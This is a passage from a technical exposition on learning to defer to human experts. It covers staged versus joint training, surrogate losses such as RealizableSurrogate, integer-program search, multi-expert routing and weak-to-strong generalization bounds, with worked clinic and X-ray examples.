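Joint training needs the human's answer for every training case, but the first stage of staged training needs only true labels. Charusaie and colleagues compare the two methods when n cases include the human's answer and a much larger number N do not. Both guarantees contain a term for the difficulty of learning the classifier. Ignoring logarithms, this term is of order √(d(H)/n) for joint training and √(d(H)/N) for staged training. If d(H) = 100, n = 1,000 and N = 100,000, these terms are 0.32 and 0.03. The terms for the rejector depend on n in both methods, so both still need on the order of 1/ε² human answers, up to a logarithm, for an excess error of ε.

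This comparison assumes realizability in the weaker sense from the first section, that H contains the Bayes-optimal classifier. That classifier is best at every input, so it remains best whichever cases the rejector sends to the human, and training it first does no harm. At the clinic with patients at 50 and 70, no cutoff is Bayes-optimal, and data from extra patients without the doctor's answers would only make staged training choose the wrong cutoff more reliably.

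In a second CIFAR-10 experiment by Charusaie and colleagues, staged training was more accurate than joint training when few images had the simulated human's answer. Joint training improved if the network first learned from all the true labels, but it was still less accurate when human answers were very scarce.

Another option is to predict the missing human answers. Mozannar and Sontag tried this on CIFAR-10H, using human answers for 5,000 images and only true labels for another 50,000. They simulated a typical annotator, who was 95.2 percent accurate, by drawing one of the roughly 50 recorded answers for each image. Since deferral depends only on whether the human is right, they trained a network to predict whether the annotator would be right and used its predictions for the 50,000 images. Joint training on the completed data then reached a system accuracy of 96.3 percent. Staged training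 reached 95.1 percent, no better than the annotator alone.

### Choosing which cases to show the human

If the learner can choose the cases, it may need far fewer human answers. Charusaie and colleagues first applied the CAL algorithm to the pair, asking for the human's answer wherever two rejectors in the version space disagreed. They could prove that this works only if there is exactly one perfect pair. For example, if the human and the classifier are both right about patients under 40, one perfect rejector may defer those patients and another may not. No human answer can eliminate either rejector, so the learner may keep asking about these patients even though deferring them has no effect on the system error.

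The second algorithm, Disagreement on Disagreements (DoD), avoids the problem by first learning when the human is wrong. It uses another hypothesis class, 𝒟, whose rules predict from the input whether the human's answer will differ from the true label.

1. Run CAL on 𝒟. Each answer it requests from the human, compared with the true label, shows which rules to discard.
2. Collect more cases with true labels but without human answers, and use a remaining rule to fill in whether the human would have been right.
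3. Return a classifier and a rejector that together make no mistakes on these completed cases.

The first step requires two assumptions to be useful: some pair in H and R has zero system error, and some rule in 𝒟 predicts the human's mistakes exactly. If both hold, the number of human answers is of order

d(𝒟) Θ log(1/ε),

up to smaller logarithmic factors, where Θ is the disagreement coefficient of 𝒟. The second step needs on the order of 1/ε² cases, but the human doesn't have to see them. As *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) points out, CAL makes the fewest possible label requests among error-free methods in the realizable setting, but it generally takes a lot of computation.

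If a doctor is right about everyone below some score and wrong about everyone above it, a dozen or so answers can locate that score to within about a point. Rare mistakes are harder to find. If the doctor errs only on a range of scores that contains 1 percent of patients, and 𝒟 consists of intervals, the coefficient Θ is about 100, as it is for the interval rules in the fourth section.

Charusaie and colleagues compare the logarithmic number with the 1/ε² from their analysis of randomly chosen cases. That analysis doesn't assume a perfect pair, so the comparison overstates the benefit of choosing the questions. If some pair is perfect, the elimination argument from the second section applies to random cases too, and the number falls to order 1/ε. The table omits all other factors.

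| Assumptions | How the learner gets human answers | Order | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perfect pair needed | Random cases | 1/ε² | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| A perfect pair exists | Random cases | 1/ε | 100 | 200 |
| A perfect pair exists and the human's mistakes are predictable | Chosen cases | log(1/ε) | 4.6 | 5.3 |

For example, a thousand classifiers and a thousand rejectors form a million pairs. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bounds from the second section are 1,682 random cases if one of the pairs is perfect and about 350,000 otherwise. Most of the saving therefore comes from having a perfect pair, before the learner chooses any questions.

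### Are human mistakes predictable enough?

The radiologist in the X-ray example violates both assumptions. No pair that includes her has an error below 3 percent, and her mistakes are not a function of the X-ray, because she is wrong about one case in ten on every kind of image. A true rule for her mistakes would have to label the same X-ray "never wrong" on some occasions and "wrong" on others. The rule "never wrong" has only about a half-percent chance of surviving 50 of her answers. CAL may end up with no rules, or with rules that happen to match her random mistakes.

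Replacing CAL with a noise-tolerant method such as A² would not be enough. This radiologist is right 90 percent of the time, so the best yes-or-no prediction is that she is always right. If the learner fills in the missing answers with that prediction, sending her every case appears to produce no errors, but the resulting pair may have an error rate of 10 percent instead of 3 percent. To find the better pair, the learner has to estimate the probability e(x) that she errs and compare it with the classifier's error probability.

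When there are only two labels, the assumption that the human's mistakes are predictable is stronger than it may look. If a known rule predicts exactly when the human is wrong, reversing the answer in those cases always gives the correct label, so anyone who had learned the rule would not need a classifier. A deferral system never reverses the human's answer, but few real experts are so reliably wrong that reversing their answers would help.

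The extra information that makes a human useful also tends to make the realizability assumption false. Mozannar and colleagues model the human as a fixed rule applied to the human's own information, which may include the patient's records. Two patients can have identical X-rays but different records, so the radiologist may be right about one and wrong about the other. She follows the same rule both times, but her mistakes look random to a learner that has only the X-rays.

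Charusaie and colleagues tested DoD on synthetic data with the same 70/30 split as the X-ray example. Inputs were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The label was always 1 above 0.3 and random below it, with equal chances of either label. The simulated human was always right below 0.3 and always wrong above it. Alone, this human errs on 70 percent of cases and the best classifier on 15 percent, but together they make no errors if the classifier defers to the human below 0.3. DoD needed fewer human answers than staged or joint training to reach a similar error. Because the data satisfy both assumptions by design, the result confirms the theory but doesn't show how the algorithm would perform with real people.

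Even the simulated human in their CIFAR-10 experiments doesn't quite fit, because it guesses on half of the ten categories and each guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right. Experts based on CIFAR-10H are less predictable still. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) divides the human labels into three groups and treats each group as an expert that answers by drawing a label at random, so the same expert can label an image correctly once and incorrectly the next time. This may exaggerate how inconsistent a single person is, since the labels come from different people.

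Simulations can also make experts too predictable. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) trains a model to generate the missing answers of ten experts from as few as two examples per category. It reports that deferral based on these generated answers performs almost as well as deferral based on all the experts' actual answers. But each expert is synthetic and labels a fixed set of categories with 100 percent accuracy. A few examples reveal much more about such an expert than about one who sometimes makes mistakes in every category.

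### Collecting answers without a perfect pair

Charusaie and colleagues expected that their approach could be extended to the agnostic setting. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for a related problem, in which a router sends each case to one of several experts, one of which may be a classifier trained beforehand. The true labels are already known, and the learner must decide which experts' answers to pay for.

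Like A², the method keeps every routing rule whose estimated loss is close to the lowest. For each case it picks one expert at random and asks for that expert's answer with a probability equal to the largest difference between the surviving rules' losses for that expert. An answer that the method had little chance of requesting gets a larger weight, which keeps the estimates correct on average. Over T cases, the expected number of requests is at most

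4θK(E\*T + a term of order √T),

again ignoring logarithms. Here θ is a version of the disagreement coefficient, K depends on the loss function, and E\* is the lowest surrogate loss of any router in the class. When E\* = 0, the number of requests grows no faster than √T, and a refined analysis reduces this to log T. Otherwise the first term grows in proportion to the number of cases. If θK = 5 and E\* = 5 percent, that term alone equals T, so the bound is no better than asking one expert about every case.

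DeSalvo and colleagues call E\* = 0 the realizable case, but E\* can be above zero even when a router never errs. Their main example is the logistic loss, which is always above zero when scores are bounded, and they need bounded scores to keep K finite.

The bound on requests also assumes that, for each case, at least one expert is right. This is weaker than assuming a perfect router, because the inputs don't have to reveal which expert that is. The assumption still fails in the X-ray example. If the radiologist's mistakes are independent of the classifier's guesses, both are wrong on the same 1.5 percent of all cases. DeSalvo and colleagues suggest adding more varied experts until someone is right about each case. In their experiments on ten datasets, each category had a simulated expert who was always right about it, so the assumption held by design. Their method matched the accuracy of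 a system that consulted every expert about every case, with fewer than 40 percent of the requests. With two experts, asking only one per case would have halved the number of requests.

Once a system is in use, the true labels may be missing too. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a setting in which a limited number of experts can review a fixed language model's answers. Only a review reveals whether the model was right. If the system stops sending one kind of case to the experts because the model seems reliable on it, it also stops collecting the evidence that could show the model is unreliable.

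## Which training methods find the best human-AI pair when none is perfect?

In a simulation where the best human-classifier pair errs on 7.5 percent of cases, an exact search over linear rules found a pair that erred on 11.2 percent. That search is practical only for moderately sized training sets. Faster methods minimize a surrogate loss, and the best of them had an error of 17.8 percent. Whether minimizing a surrogate leads to the best pair depends on the surrogate's theoretical guarantees, and the most common guarantee provides little assurance for linear rules.

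### Three guarantees for a surrogate loss

Most deferral models compute a score for each label and one more for deferral, and take the option with the highest score. The scores therefore define the classifier and the rejector together. During training, the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Let q_y be the share of the true label and q_d the share of deferral, and let c be 1 if the human is right about the case and 0 otherwise. Mozannar and Sontag's cross-entropy surrogate is then

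−log q_y − c log q_d.

This loss is Bayes-consistent, which means minimizing it over all possible functions also minimizes the system error. The guarantee holds for every distribution, whether or not a perfect pair exists. But it assumes the learner can choose any function, which isn't true when the learner is limited to linear models.

Suppose a third of patients score 30 and are ill, a third score 50 and are healthy, and a third score 70 and are ill. The doctor is right only about the patients at 30. A system with linear scores can make no mistakes by sending those patients to the doctor and predicting disease above a cutoff of 60 for everyone else. Minimizing the cross-entropy surrogate over linear scores produces a different system. Because the doctor is right about the patients at 30, the loss contains both terms there, so predicting disease for them lowers the loss even though the system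 ignores that prediction. Once the deferral score has adjusted, the remaining loss is the classifier's ordinary logistic loss on all three groups, plus a constant. No sloping line fits ill, healthy, ill in that order, so the best line is flat and gives everyone a two-thirds chance of disease. The system then calls the patients at 50 ill, and deferring them would not help because the doctor is wrong about them too, so the system error is one third. Joint training with this loss does no better here than training the classifier first.

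A loss is realizable consistent for a given class of pairs if, whenever some pair in the class has zero system error, minimizing the loss within the class also gives zero system error. Mozannar and colleagues proved that the cross-entropy surrogate lacks this property, using an example with four groups and three labels. Realizable consistency gives no guarantee when even the best pair in the class sometimes makes mistakes.

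An H-consistency bound applies to a particular class H and to every distribution. It has the form

system excess + system gap ≤ Γ(surrogate excess + surrogate gap),

where each excess is measured from the lowest value that any member of H reaches, and Γ is a function that never decreases and has Γ(0) = 0. The gap is the lowest average loss in H minus the average that would be possible if the learner could pick a different member of H for each input. If H contains every function, both gaps are zero and the bound implies Bayes consistency. For linear scores in the three-group example, the cross-entropy surrogate has a gap of 0.92 (with logarithms to base 2), so even a learner that minimizes it perfectly has no assurance of a low system error.

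In ordinary classification, the surrogate gap vanishes when a perfect rule exists, so an H-consistency bound implies realizable consistency. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) point out in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that this implication fails for deferral. The cross-entropy surrogate has H-consistency bounds but can fail to find a perfect human-classifier pair even when one exists. An older loss, which treats the human and the classifier as a "mixture of experts", is realizable-consistent but not Bayes-consistent.

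### Why even a perfect pair is hard to find

When a single halfspace fits the data perfectly, linear programming finds it quickly. Adding a human to the system removes this advantage. Mozannar and colleagues prove that even when some halfspace classifier and halfspace rejector together have zero system error, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a pair of halfspaces with an error of ½ − ε or less, for any constant ε > 0, unless NP = RP. That equality would give fast randomized algorithms for many problems that researchers believe are intractable.

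The proof starts from the problem of learning an intersection of two halfspaces, g₁ and g₂, which labels a patient ill only if both of them do. Suppose the doctor calls everyone healthy, g₁ is the classifier, and the pair defers to the doctor whenever g₂ outputs "healthy". If g₂ outputs "healthy", the doctor's label matches the intersection's, and if g₂ outputs "ill", the label from g₁ does. The pair and the intersection therefore label every patient the same way, so an algorithm that found a good pair would also find a good intersection. Khot and Saket showed in 2011 that finding a good intersection is hard even when a perfect one exists.

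If no pair is perfect, we can prove a similar result by assuming a doctor who is always wrong. Deferring to this doctor never helps, so a good pair must contain a halfspace that performs well on noisy labels, which is hard to find, as shown in the third section. Both proofs assume unrealistically bad doctors, so the problem may be much easier with a competent doctor and ordinary patients.

### A loss that leaves deferred cases alone

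Mozannar and colleagues designed a loss for the realizable case, which they call RealizableSurrogate. In the notation above, it is

−2 log₂(q_y + c q_d).

The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the system would answer correctly if it picked an option at random according to the shares. When the human is wrong, c = 0 and only a larger share for the true label can reduce the loss, but when the human is right, a larger share for deferral can reduce it just as much.

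Suppose the human is right about a patient, and the shares are 98 percent for deferral and 1 percent for each of two labels. The RealizableSurrogate loss is −2 log₂(0.99), or 0.03, so training can barely lower it. The cross-entropy surrogate, also in base 2, is 6.67 because the true label's share is so small. It would fall to 2 if deferral and the true label had half each. Training with the cross-entropy surrogate therefore pushes the classifier to fit a case that the human already handles.

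The proof of realizable consistency first shows that the average loss is never below the system error. Whenever the system is wrong, some wrong option has a share at least as large as each correct one, so q_y + c q_d is at most 2/3 and the loss is at least 1.17. The proof then shows that the minimum loss is zero if a perfect pair exists, because multiplying that pair's scores by ever larger numbers brings its loss arbitrarily close to zero. A pair that reaches this minimum therefore has zero system error. The argument requires a class that still contains the scores after this multiplication, as linear models and many neural networks do.

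The loss is smooth but not convex, so gradient descent may stop before it reaches the minimum. Mozannar and colleagues note that a convex loss that provably worked for linear rules would contradict their hardness theorem. For real data, they also add ordinary classification loss with a weight of 1 − α, because the deferred cases are still useful for training a complex classifier. The realizable guarantee no longer holds when α is below 1.

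They could not determine whether RealizableSurrogate is also Bayes-consistent, and left open the problem of finding a loss with both properties. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that RealizableSurrogate has both. They observed that when the human is wrong about a case, only predicting the true label counts as a success, but when the human is right, deferring does too. They then replaced the count of failures with a decreasing function Ψ, applied to q_y when the human is wrong and to q_y + q_d when the human is right. Taking Ψ(t) = −log t gives RealizableSurrogate, up to a constant factor.

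For this version, with natural logarithms and no factor of 2, a surrogate loss within t of its minimum over all functions guarantees a system error within √(2t) of its own minimum. For example, if the loss is within 0.0002 of its minimum, the system error is within 2 percentage points of the lowest possible. With Ψ(t) = 1 − t the bound is linear, and it also holds when deferral has other costs, such as a fee for the expert's time. But if every deferral costs something, the problem is realizable with zero total cost only if the classifier is perfect by itself.

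The two properties together still don't cover the most common situation, in which the class is restricted and every pair errs. Bayes consistency doesn't apply to a restricted class, realizable consistency requires a perfect pair, and the H-consistency bound may contain a large gap.

### Exact search with an integer program

For linear rules, it is possible to minimize the number of system errors on the training data directly. Mozannar and colleagues write the task as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and the constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. For training case i, let rᵢ = 1 if the system defers, tᵢ = 1 if the classifier is wrong, and eᵢ = 1 if the human is wrong. The number of system errors is the sum of

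(1 − rᵢ)tᵢ + rᵢeᵢ.

The human's answers are in the data, so eᵢ is known, but (1 − rᵢ)tᵢ is not linear because it multiplies two unknowns. Since both are 0 or 1, the product equals max(0, tᵢ − rᵢ). The program replaces the product with a new variable φᵢ, subject to φᵢ ≥ 0 and φᵢ ≥ tᵢ − rᵢ. Minimizing the total lowers φᵢ to that maximum.

More constraints connect these variables to the weights of the two halfspaces, w for the classifier and v for the rejector. With labels yᵢ of +1 and −1, they are

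K tᵢ ≥ γ − yᵢ(w·xᵢ)

and

K(rᵢ − 1) + γrᵢ ≤ v·xᵢ ≤ Krᵢ + γ(rᵢ − 1).

Here K is a limit on the size of the scores, and γ is a small positive margin. If the classifier's score has the wrong sign, the right side of the first inequality is positive and tᵢ must be 1. If rᵢ = 1, the rejector's score must lie between γ and K, and if rᵢ = 0, between −K and −γ. The margin must be positive because with γ = 0, the program could set v to zero and choose rᵢ freely for each case, without any rule that would apply to new patients.

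With 1,000 training cases and 30 measurements, the program has 2,000 yes-or-no variables and 1,060 continuous ones. Commercial solvers can handle problems of this size, but running time rises with the number of cases. A clinic can add its own linear constraints, such as a cap on the share of deferred patients or equal error rates for two groups. Because the program fits the training data as closely as possible, it can overfit, so Mozannar and colleagues recommend a carefully tuned penalty on large weights.

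### Results with and without a perfect pair

To test the methods on realizable data, Mozannar and colleagues drew two random halfspaces to serve as the perfect classifier and rejector for cases with 30 measurements. They used the classifier to label the cases the rejector kept and a coin toss to label the cases it deferred. The simulated human was always right about the deferred cases and wrong about 30 percent of the others. The integer program and RealizableSurrogate came close to zero error, while most other methods stayed well above it.

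A noisier simulation with 1,000 training cases replaced 10 percent of the labels on the classifier's side with coin tosses, so even the true halfspace errs on 5 percent of those cases. The human erred on 10 percent of the cases on the other side. If the two sides are equally large, the best pair errs on 7.5 percent of all cases, which matches the optimum that Mozannar and colleagues report. The integer program had an error rate of 11.2 percent, RealizableSurrogate 17.8 percent, and the best of the earlier methods, the cross-entropy surrogate, 21.4 percent. Since the integer program minimizes training error directly, most of the 3.7 points between it and the optimum probably come from the limited sample. The 6.6 points between RealizableSurrogate and the integer program would then come from minimizing something other than training error or from stopping at a local minimum.

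The next table gives theoretical guarantees and system accuracies from separate runs. Verma and Nalisnick's one-versus-all surrogate trains a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label and for deferral. The last column uses a simulated human who, like the one in the previous section, is perfect on half of the CIFAR-10 categories.

| Loss | Bayes-consistent | Realizable-consistent | Simulated, perfect pair exists | Simulated, no perfect pair | CIFAR-10 |
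|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealizableSurrogate | yes | yes | 97.9% | 87.9% | 79.5% |
| Cross-entropy | yes | no | 89.1% | 82.8% | 78.5% |
| One-versus-all | yes | no | 91.8% | 83.9% | 78.6% |
| Mixture of experts | no | yes | 99.2% | 77.4% | 55.0% |

Mozannar and colleagues write that every earlier method failed on the realizable data, but by these figures the mixture-of-experts loss did best there. It did worst on both of the other tasks, which suggests that realizable consistency alone helps little when even the best human-AI pair makes errors.

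On real data, the choice of loss mattered much less. Mozannar and colleagues report results for nine tasks with recorded human answers, including hate speech, predictions of reoffending, and chest X-rays. RealizableSurrogate had the highest accuracy on three tasks and was within 1.2 percentage points of the best method on the other six. A simple method that defers whenever the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold, without considering where the human is strong, had the highest accuracy on four. For two further chest conditions, no method produced a team more accurate than the human alone. Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared six losses on three of the same datasets, and the average accuracies on each dataset differed by less than one percentage point.

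These results support Mozannar and colleagues' advice to start with a standard classifier and a separate model of when the human is right, and to defer when the human is more likely to be right than the classifier. The researchers recommend the integer program when data are scarce and linear rules suit the task, and RealizableSurrogate more broadly, especially when the model must be small.

### Several fallible experts

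A system can sometimes choose among several experts, who may be people or other models. As with a single human, the best decision for each input is to use the option most likely to be right. The lowest possible system error is therefore the smallest error probability among the options for each input, averaged over all inputs.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended their family of losses to this setting. The main example, with Ψ(t) = 1 − t, simplifies to

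1 − (q_y + the shares of all experts who are right).

This is the probability that the system would answer wrongly if it picked an option at random according to its shares. The loss is realizable-consistent and has an H-consistency bound, in which the surrogate excess and gap are multiplied by the number of labels plus the number of experts (12 for ten labels and two experts). The proof of realizable consistency does not cover the logarithmic version when there are two or more experts.

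On simulated data with a perfect linear solution, the new losses came close to 100 percent accuracy and the earlier ones did not. On four image datasets, with two simulated experts who each knew a different 30 percent of the categories, the new loss was only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the better of two earlier losses. Mao and colleagues claim only to match the earlier methods there. But the share of cases left to the experts differed widely. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, the classifier decided 27 percent of cases with the new loss, compared with 65 and 79 percent with the others. When experts' time is expensive, this could matter more than the difference in accuracy.

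Many applications start with an existing classifier, so the learner only has to train a router that chooses among the classifier and the experts. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) had obtained realizable consistency for such routers when each consultation has a constant cost. It also extends deferral to numerical predictions, with H-consistency bounds for any bounded loss. The 2025 losses account for whether the expert is right, which a constant cost does not, and for two options they need no further assumption about when each one is right.

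With more than two options, the guarantees assume that at most one of them is right about any given case. This is almost the reverse of DeSalvo and colleagues' assumption, in the previous section, that at least one expert is always right. It is also unrealistic for good experts. If three experts are each right 90 percent of the time, independently of one another, at most one of them is right in only 2.8 percent of cases. The assumption held in the experiments because the three experts were designed to know separate sets of categories.

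Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, trace several training problems to scoring labels and experts together. Softmax shares must add up to 1, but experts' chances of being right need not, since all may be right at once. The multi-expert version of the cross-entropy surrogate adds a term for every expert who is right, so a case that six of eight experts get right has seven terms and seven times its usual weight in training. Training therefore focuses on easy cases, where the experts agree, instead of those where the choice between them matters. The shares also shrink as experts are added. If the label is certain and eight experts are each right 90 percent of the time, the best share for the true label is 1/(1 + 7.2), or 12 percent.

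An alternative by Liu and colleagues rewards only the highest-scoring of the experts who are right. This limits the weight of each case but lowers the scores of the other experts who were right, so a specialist who starts with a low score may never recover. The 2025 loss by Mao and colleagues avoids both problems, but on any single case it doesn't distinguish among the experts who were right. It can still lead to the best decision, because more reliable experts are right more often over many cases, but it doesn't estimate how reliable each one is.

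Montreuil and colleagues instead use a softmax for the labels only and a separate yes-or-no prediction of whether each expert will be right. Over all functions, minimizing their loss recovers the true probabilities, however often the experts err. Their bound on the excess system error contains the constant

max(2√2, √(2J/λ)),

where J is the number of experts and λ is the weight of the expert predictions in the loss. With 40 experts and λ = 1 the constant is 8.9. If λ grows in proportion to J, it doesn't increase with the number of experts.

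This guarantee doesn't cover the best pair in a restricted class. With linear scores, the loss would fail on the three groups at the start of this section, because it trains the label scores on every patient, whatever the doctor can do. The best line is again flat, and the system error is one third. In practice the method may be more dependable than this example suggests. Montreuil and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10H and Covertype, a dataset of forest types. It was the only method in their comparison that outperformed a classifier working alone on all three datasets.

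### Choosing pairs while cases arrive

The methods so far train on a fixed set of cases, and Mozannar and colleagues name online deferral as a direction for future work. The weighted voting scheme from the fifth section already provides a guarantee for online deferral that doesn't require a perfect pair. The scheme can treat each pair of a classifier and a rejector as one rule, which is wrong if it defers and the human errs, or if it doesn't defer and the classifier errs. With 1,000 pairs and 10,000 cases, the earlier bound of 186 extra mistakes applies, so if the best pair errs on 7.5 percent of cases, the learner is expected to err on at most about 9.4 percent.

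The same scheme can choose among several experts without looking at the inputs. With five experts and 10,000 cases, it makes at most about 90 more mistakes on average than the best single expert. Both bounds hold even if the experts get better or worse over time, but the comparison is with one pair or expert fixed for the whole sequence.

The scheme needs a weight for every pair, which is impractical for large classes such as pairs of halfspaces. It also requires feedback after each case on whether the human would have been right, including the cases the classifier decided. A clinic that consults its doctor only about deferred patients doesn't have this information. It faces something closer to the bandit problem, and may have to send the doctor some patients the classifier could have handled, just to find out how reliable the doctor is.

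## What can be learned from a human teacher who is often wrong?

A learner can become more accurate than the person who labels its training data if that person's mistakes are random, or if the learner's hypothesis class can't reproduce them. If the class can reproduce the mistakes, more labels make the learner better at predicting what the teacher would say without making it more accurate.

### Three doctors who err equally often

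Suppose three doctors each mislabel 20 percent of the patients at the clinic with the sharp cutoff at 60. The careless doctor makes mistakes at random, whatever the patient's score. The lenient doctor calls everyone between 60 and 80 healthy. The suspicious doctor believes that very low scores also indicate disease and calls everyone below 20 ill. For each doctor, a learner picks the cutoff that best fits that doctor's labels.

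| Teacher | Teacher's error | Best-fitting cutoff | Its disagreement with the teacher | Its error on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless doctor | 20% | 60 | 20% | 0% |
| Lenient doctor | 20% | 80 | 0% | 20% |
| Suspicious doctor | 20% | 60 | 20% | 0% |

A learner taught by the careless doctor approaches the truth, but slowly. By the third section's bound for random flips, about 5,000 labels are enough to choose among about a thousand cutoffs, spaced a tenth of a point apart, with an error of at most 1 percent and 95 percent confidence. The lenient doctor's labels contain no noise, so 369 are enough to place the cutoff within a point of 80. But the learner then misclassifies 19 to 21 percent of patients, and more labels only narrow that range around 20 percent.

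The suspicious doctor's mistakes are as systematic as the lenient doctor's, but no cutoff can call patients ill below 20 and healthy from 20 to 60, so the learner does best to ignore the mistaken belief. A richer class, whose rules could flag both very low and very high scores, would fit this doctor's labels perfectly and misdiagnose the same patients. What can be learned from a fallible teacher therefore depends on whether the class can match both the truth and the teacher's mistakes.

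### A strong student with a weak teacher

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, their term for a model outperforming the weaker model whose labels it learned from. The weaker model stood in for people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. According to *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024), the OpenAI team trained GPT-2 on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained the much larger GPT-4 on GPT-2's labels. GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 on a variety of tasks, though not as well as when it learned from correct labels. The improvement was larger where GPT-4 disagreed more with GPT-2.

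Charikar and colleagues proved a theorem that explains this pattern for predictions that are numbers, such as a patient's risk of disease. Let d(f, g) be the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over all inputs. Let f\* be the true function, w the teacher's, and V the set of functions the student can learn. With unlimited labels from the teacher, the student learns s, the member of V closest to w. The remaining distance d(s, w) is called the misfit. The theorem assumes that f\* belongs to V, which is realizability, and that V is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. Convexity holds when training adjusts only a linear final layer of a network, which is a common way to adapt a pretrained model. Under these assumptions,

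d(s, f\*) ≤ d(w, f\*) − d(s, w).

If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

To prove this, write f\* − w as (f\* − s) + (s − w) and expand the square:

d(w, f\*) = d(s, f\*) + d(s, w) + 2E[(f\* − s)(s − w)],

where E is the average over inputs. The theorem follows if the last term is not negative. Consider the function s + t(f\* − s), which lies a fraction t of the way from s to f\*. It belongs to V because V is convex and contains both ends. No member of V is closer to w than s is, so moving towards f\* cannot reduce the distance to w:

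t²d(s, f\*) + 2tE[(f\* − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0.

Dividing by t and letting t go to zero gives the required inequality. Geometrically, s is the projection of w onto V, and the angle at s between the directions to w and to f\* is at least 90 degrees.

The proof needs realizability to ensure that the path from s to f\* lies inside V. If f\* lies outside V, the path may too, and some function on it may be closer to w than s is.

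The same step also requires convexity, which cutoff rules lack. The average of two cutoff rules outputs one half for scores between the cutoffs, which no cutoff rule does. Suppose the correct cutoff is 60, and a doctor wrongly calls everyone between 25 and 45 ill but is right about everyone else. A cutoff of 60 disagrees with the doctor about 20 percent of patients, but a cutoff of 25 disagrees about only 15 percent, so the learner picks 25. Subtracting this 15 percent misfit from the doctor's 20 percent error would suggest that the learner's error is 5 percent. The learner is wrong about everyone from 25 to 60, or 35 percent of patients, even though the class contains a perfect rule.

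### When the student cannot represent the truth

A student that can't represent the truth may do worse than its teacher even if V is convex. Suppose a clinic has two equally common groups of patients, and the student can only assign the same risk to everyone. The teacher gives one group a risk of 0.9 and the other 0.3, so the student learns the average, 0.6. The student differs from the teacher by 0.3 in each group, so the misfit is 0.3² = 0.09.

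If the true risk is 0.5 in both groups, the teacher's error is (0.4² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.10 and the student's is 0.01, which matches the theorem. If the true risks are 0.8 and 0.2, the teacher's error is only 0.01, while the student's is (0.2² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.10. Subtracting the misfit from the teacher's error would then give −0.08, which is impossible for a squared error.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version without realizability. Let A be the smallest error of any function in V, the counterpart of L\* for squared loss. If the student learns from n examples labelled by the teacher, and all functions involved are bounded, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most

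teacher's error − misfit + O(√A) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((ln(1/δ)/n)^¼),

where C measures the complexity of the student's class. Halving the last two terms takes sixteen times as many labels, and no number of labels reduces the term √A. Even a small A can make the bound useless. With a teacher's error of 0.10 and a misfit of 0.04, an A of 0.01 adds at least

2A + 2√(0.10A) = 0.083

in their proof. The bound rises from 0.06 to more than 0.14, so it no longer guarantees any improvement on the teacher.

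The student's improvement over the teacher has an exact formula when V contains every weighted sum of its members, as it does for linear models. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) divides the teacher's error into a part that the student can represent and therefore inherits, and a part that the student filters out. The student's error is A plus the inherited part, so its improvement over the teacher is the filtered part minus A. With true risks of 0.5 in both groups, A is zero and the student filters out 0.09 of the teacher's 0.10 error. With true risks of 0.8 and 0.2, A is 0.09 and the student filters out nothing, because the teacher's estimates are 0.1 too high in both groups and the student can represent that mistake.

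The teacher's labels and the student's predictions are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which case is true. Li and Cai construct a similar pair of cases and prove that, without correct labels, any method of deciding whether the student will beat its teacher is wrong at least half the time in one of them. Correct labels settle the question, and the number needed grows as 1/γ², where γ is the size of the improvement or loss. At the clinic, a few dozen confirmed diagnoses would probably be enough to tell a risk of 0.8 from one of 0.5.

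This also makes a teacher's accuracy an unreliable guide to its value to the student. In another of their examples, the teachers' average error is 5 in both situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In a simulation with several teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when errors were more structured. All their experiments use synthetic data, and they do not establish how often accuracy and value diverge in practice.

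### How large are the measured gains?

On synthetic data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was almost equal to the misfit, even in tests where the student could not represent the truth exactly. The two matched less closely on real molecules. For those tests, they used three datasets of physical properties such as solubility, a large pretrained student, and eight much smaller teachers for each dataset. In all 24 combinations, the average gain was smaller than the misfit. In five of them, the misfit was larger than the teacher's entire error, which they take as a sign that the additional error terms matter.

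The difference was still somewhat useful for choosing a teacher. On two datasets, the teacher with the smallest difference produced the best student. On the third, that teacher's student had an error of 5.0, compared with 3.8 for the best student.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of loss functions that includes squared loss and the KL divergence from the fifth section. The theorem then applies to classifiers that output probabilities. The projection argument generalizes only if the student minimizes D(s‖w), whereas ordinary training minimizes D(w‖s). Standard logistic classifiers do not form a convex set, so the student averages k of them, which adds an error of order 1/√k. The result concerns cross-entropy loss and does not guarantee more correct answers.

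With k = 100, Mulgund and Pabbaraju used GPT-2 to teach three larger versions of itself on four language tasks. Every student had a lower loss than its teacher, and students with a larger misfit generally had a lower loss. But the gains were consistently smaller than the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the shortfall to a failure of realizability, since the larger models had a substantial loss even after training on correct labels. To test this explanation, they measured the gain against the predictions of the best strong model trained on correct labels, instead of against the true labels. The student could represent those predictions by construction, and the gain was much closer to the misfit. This comparison covered image classifiers as well as the language tasks.

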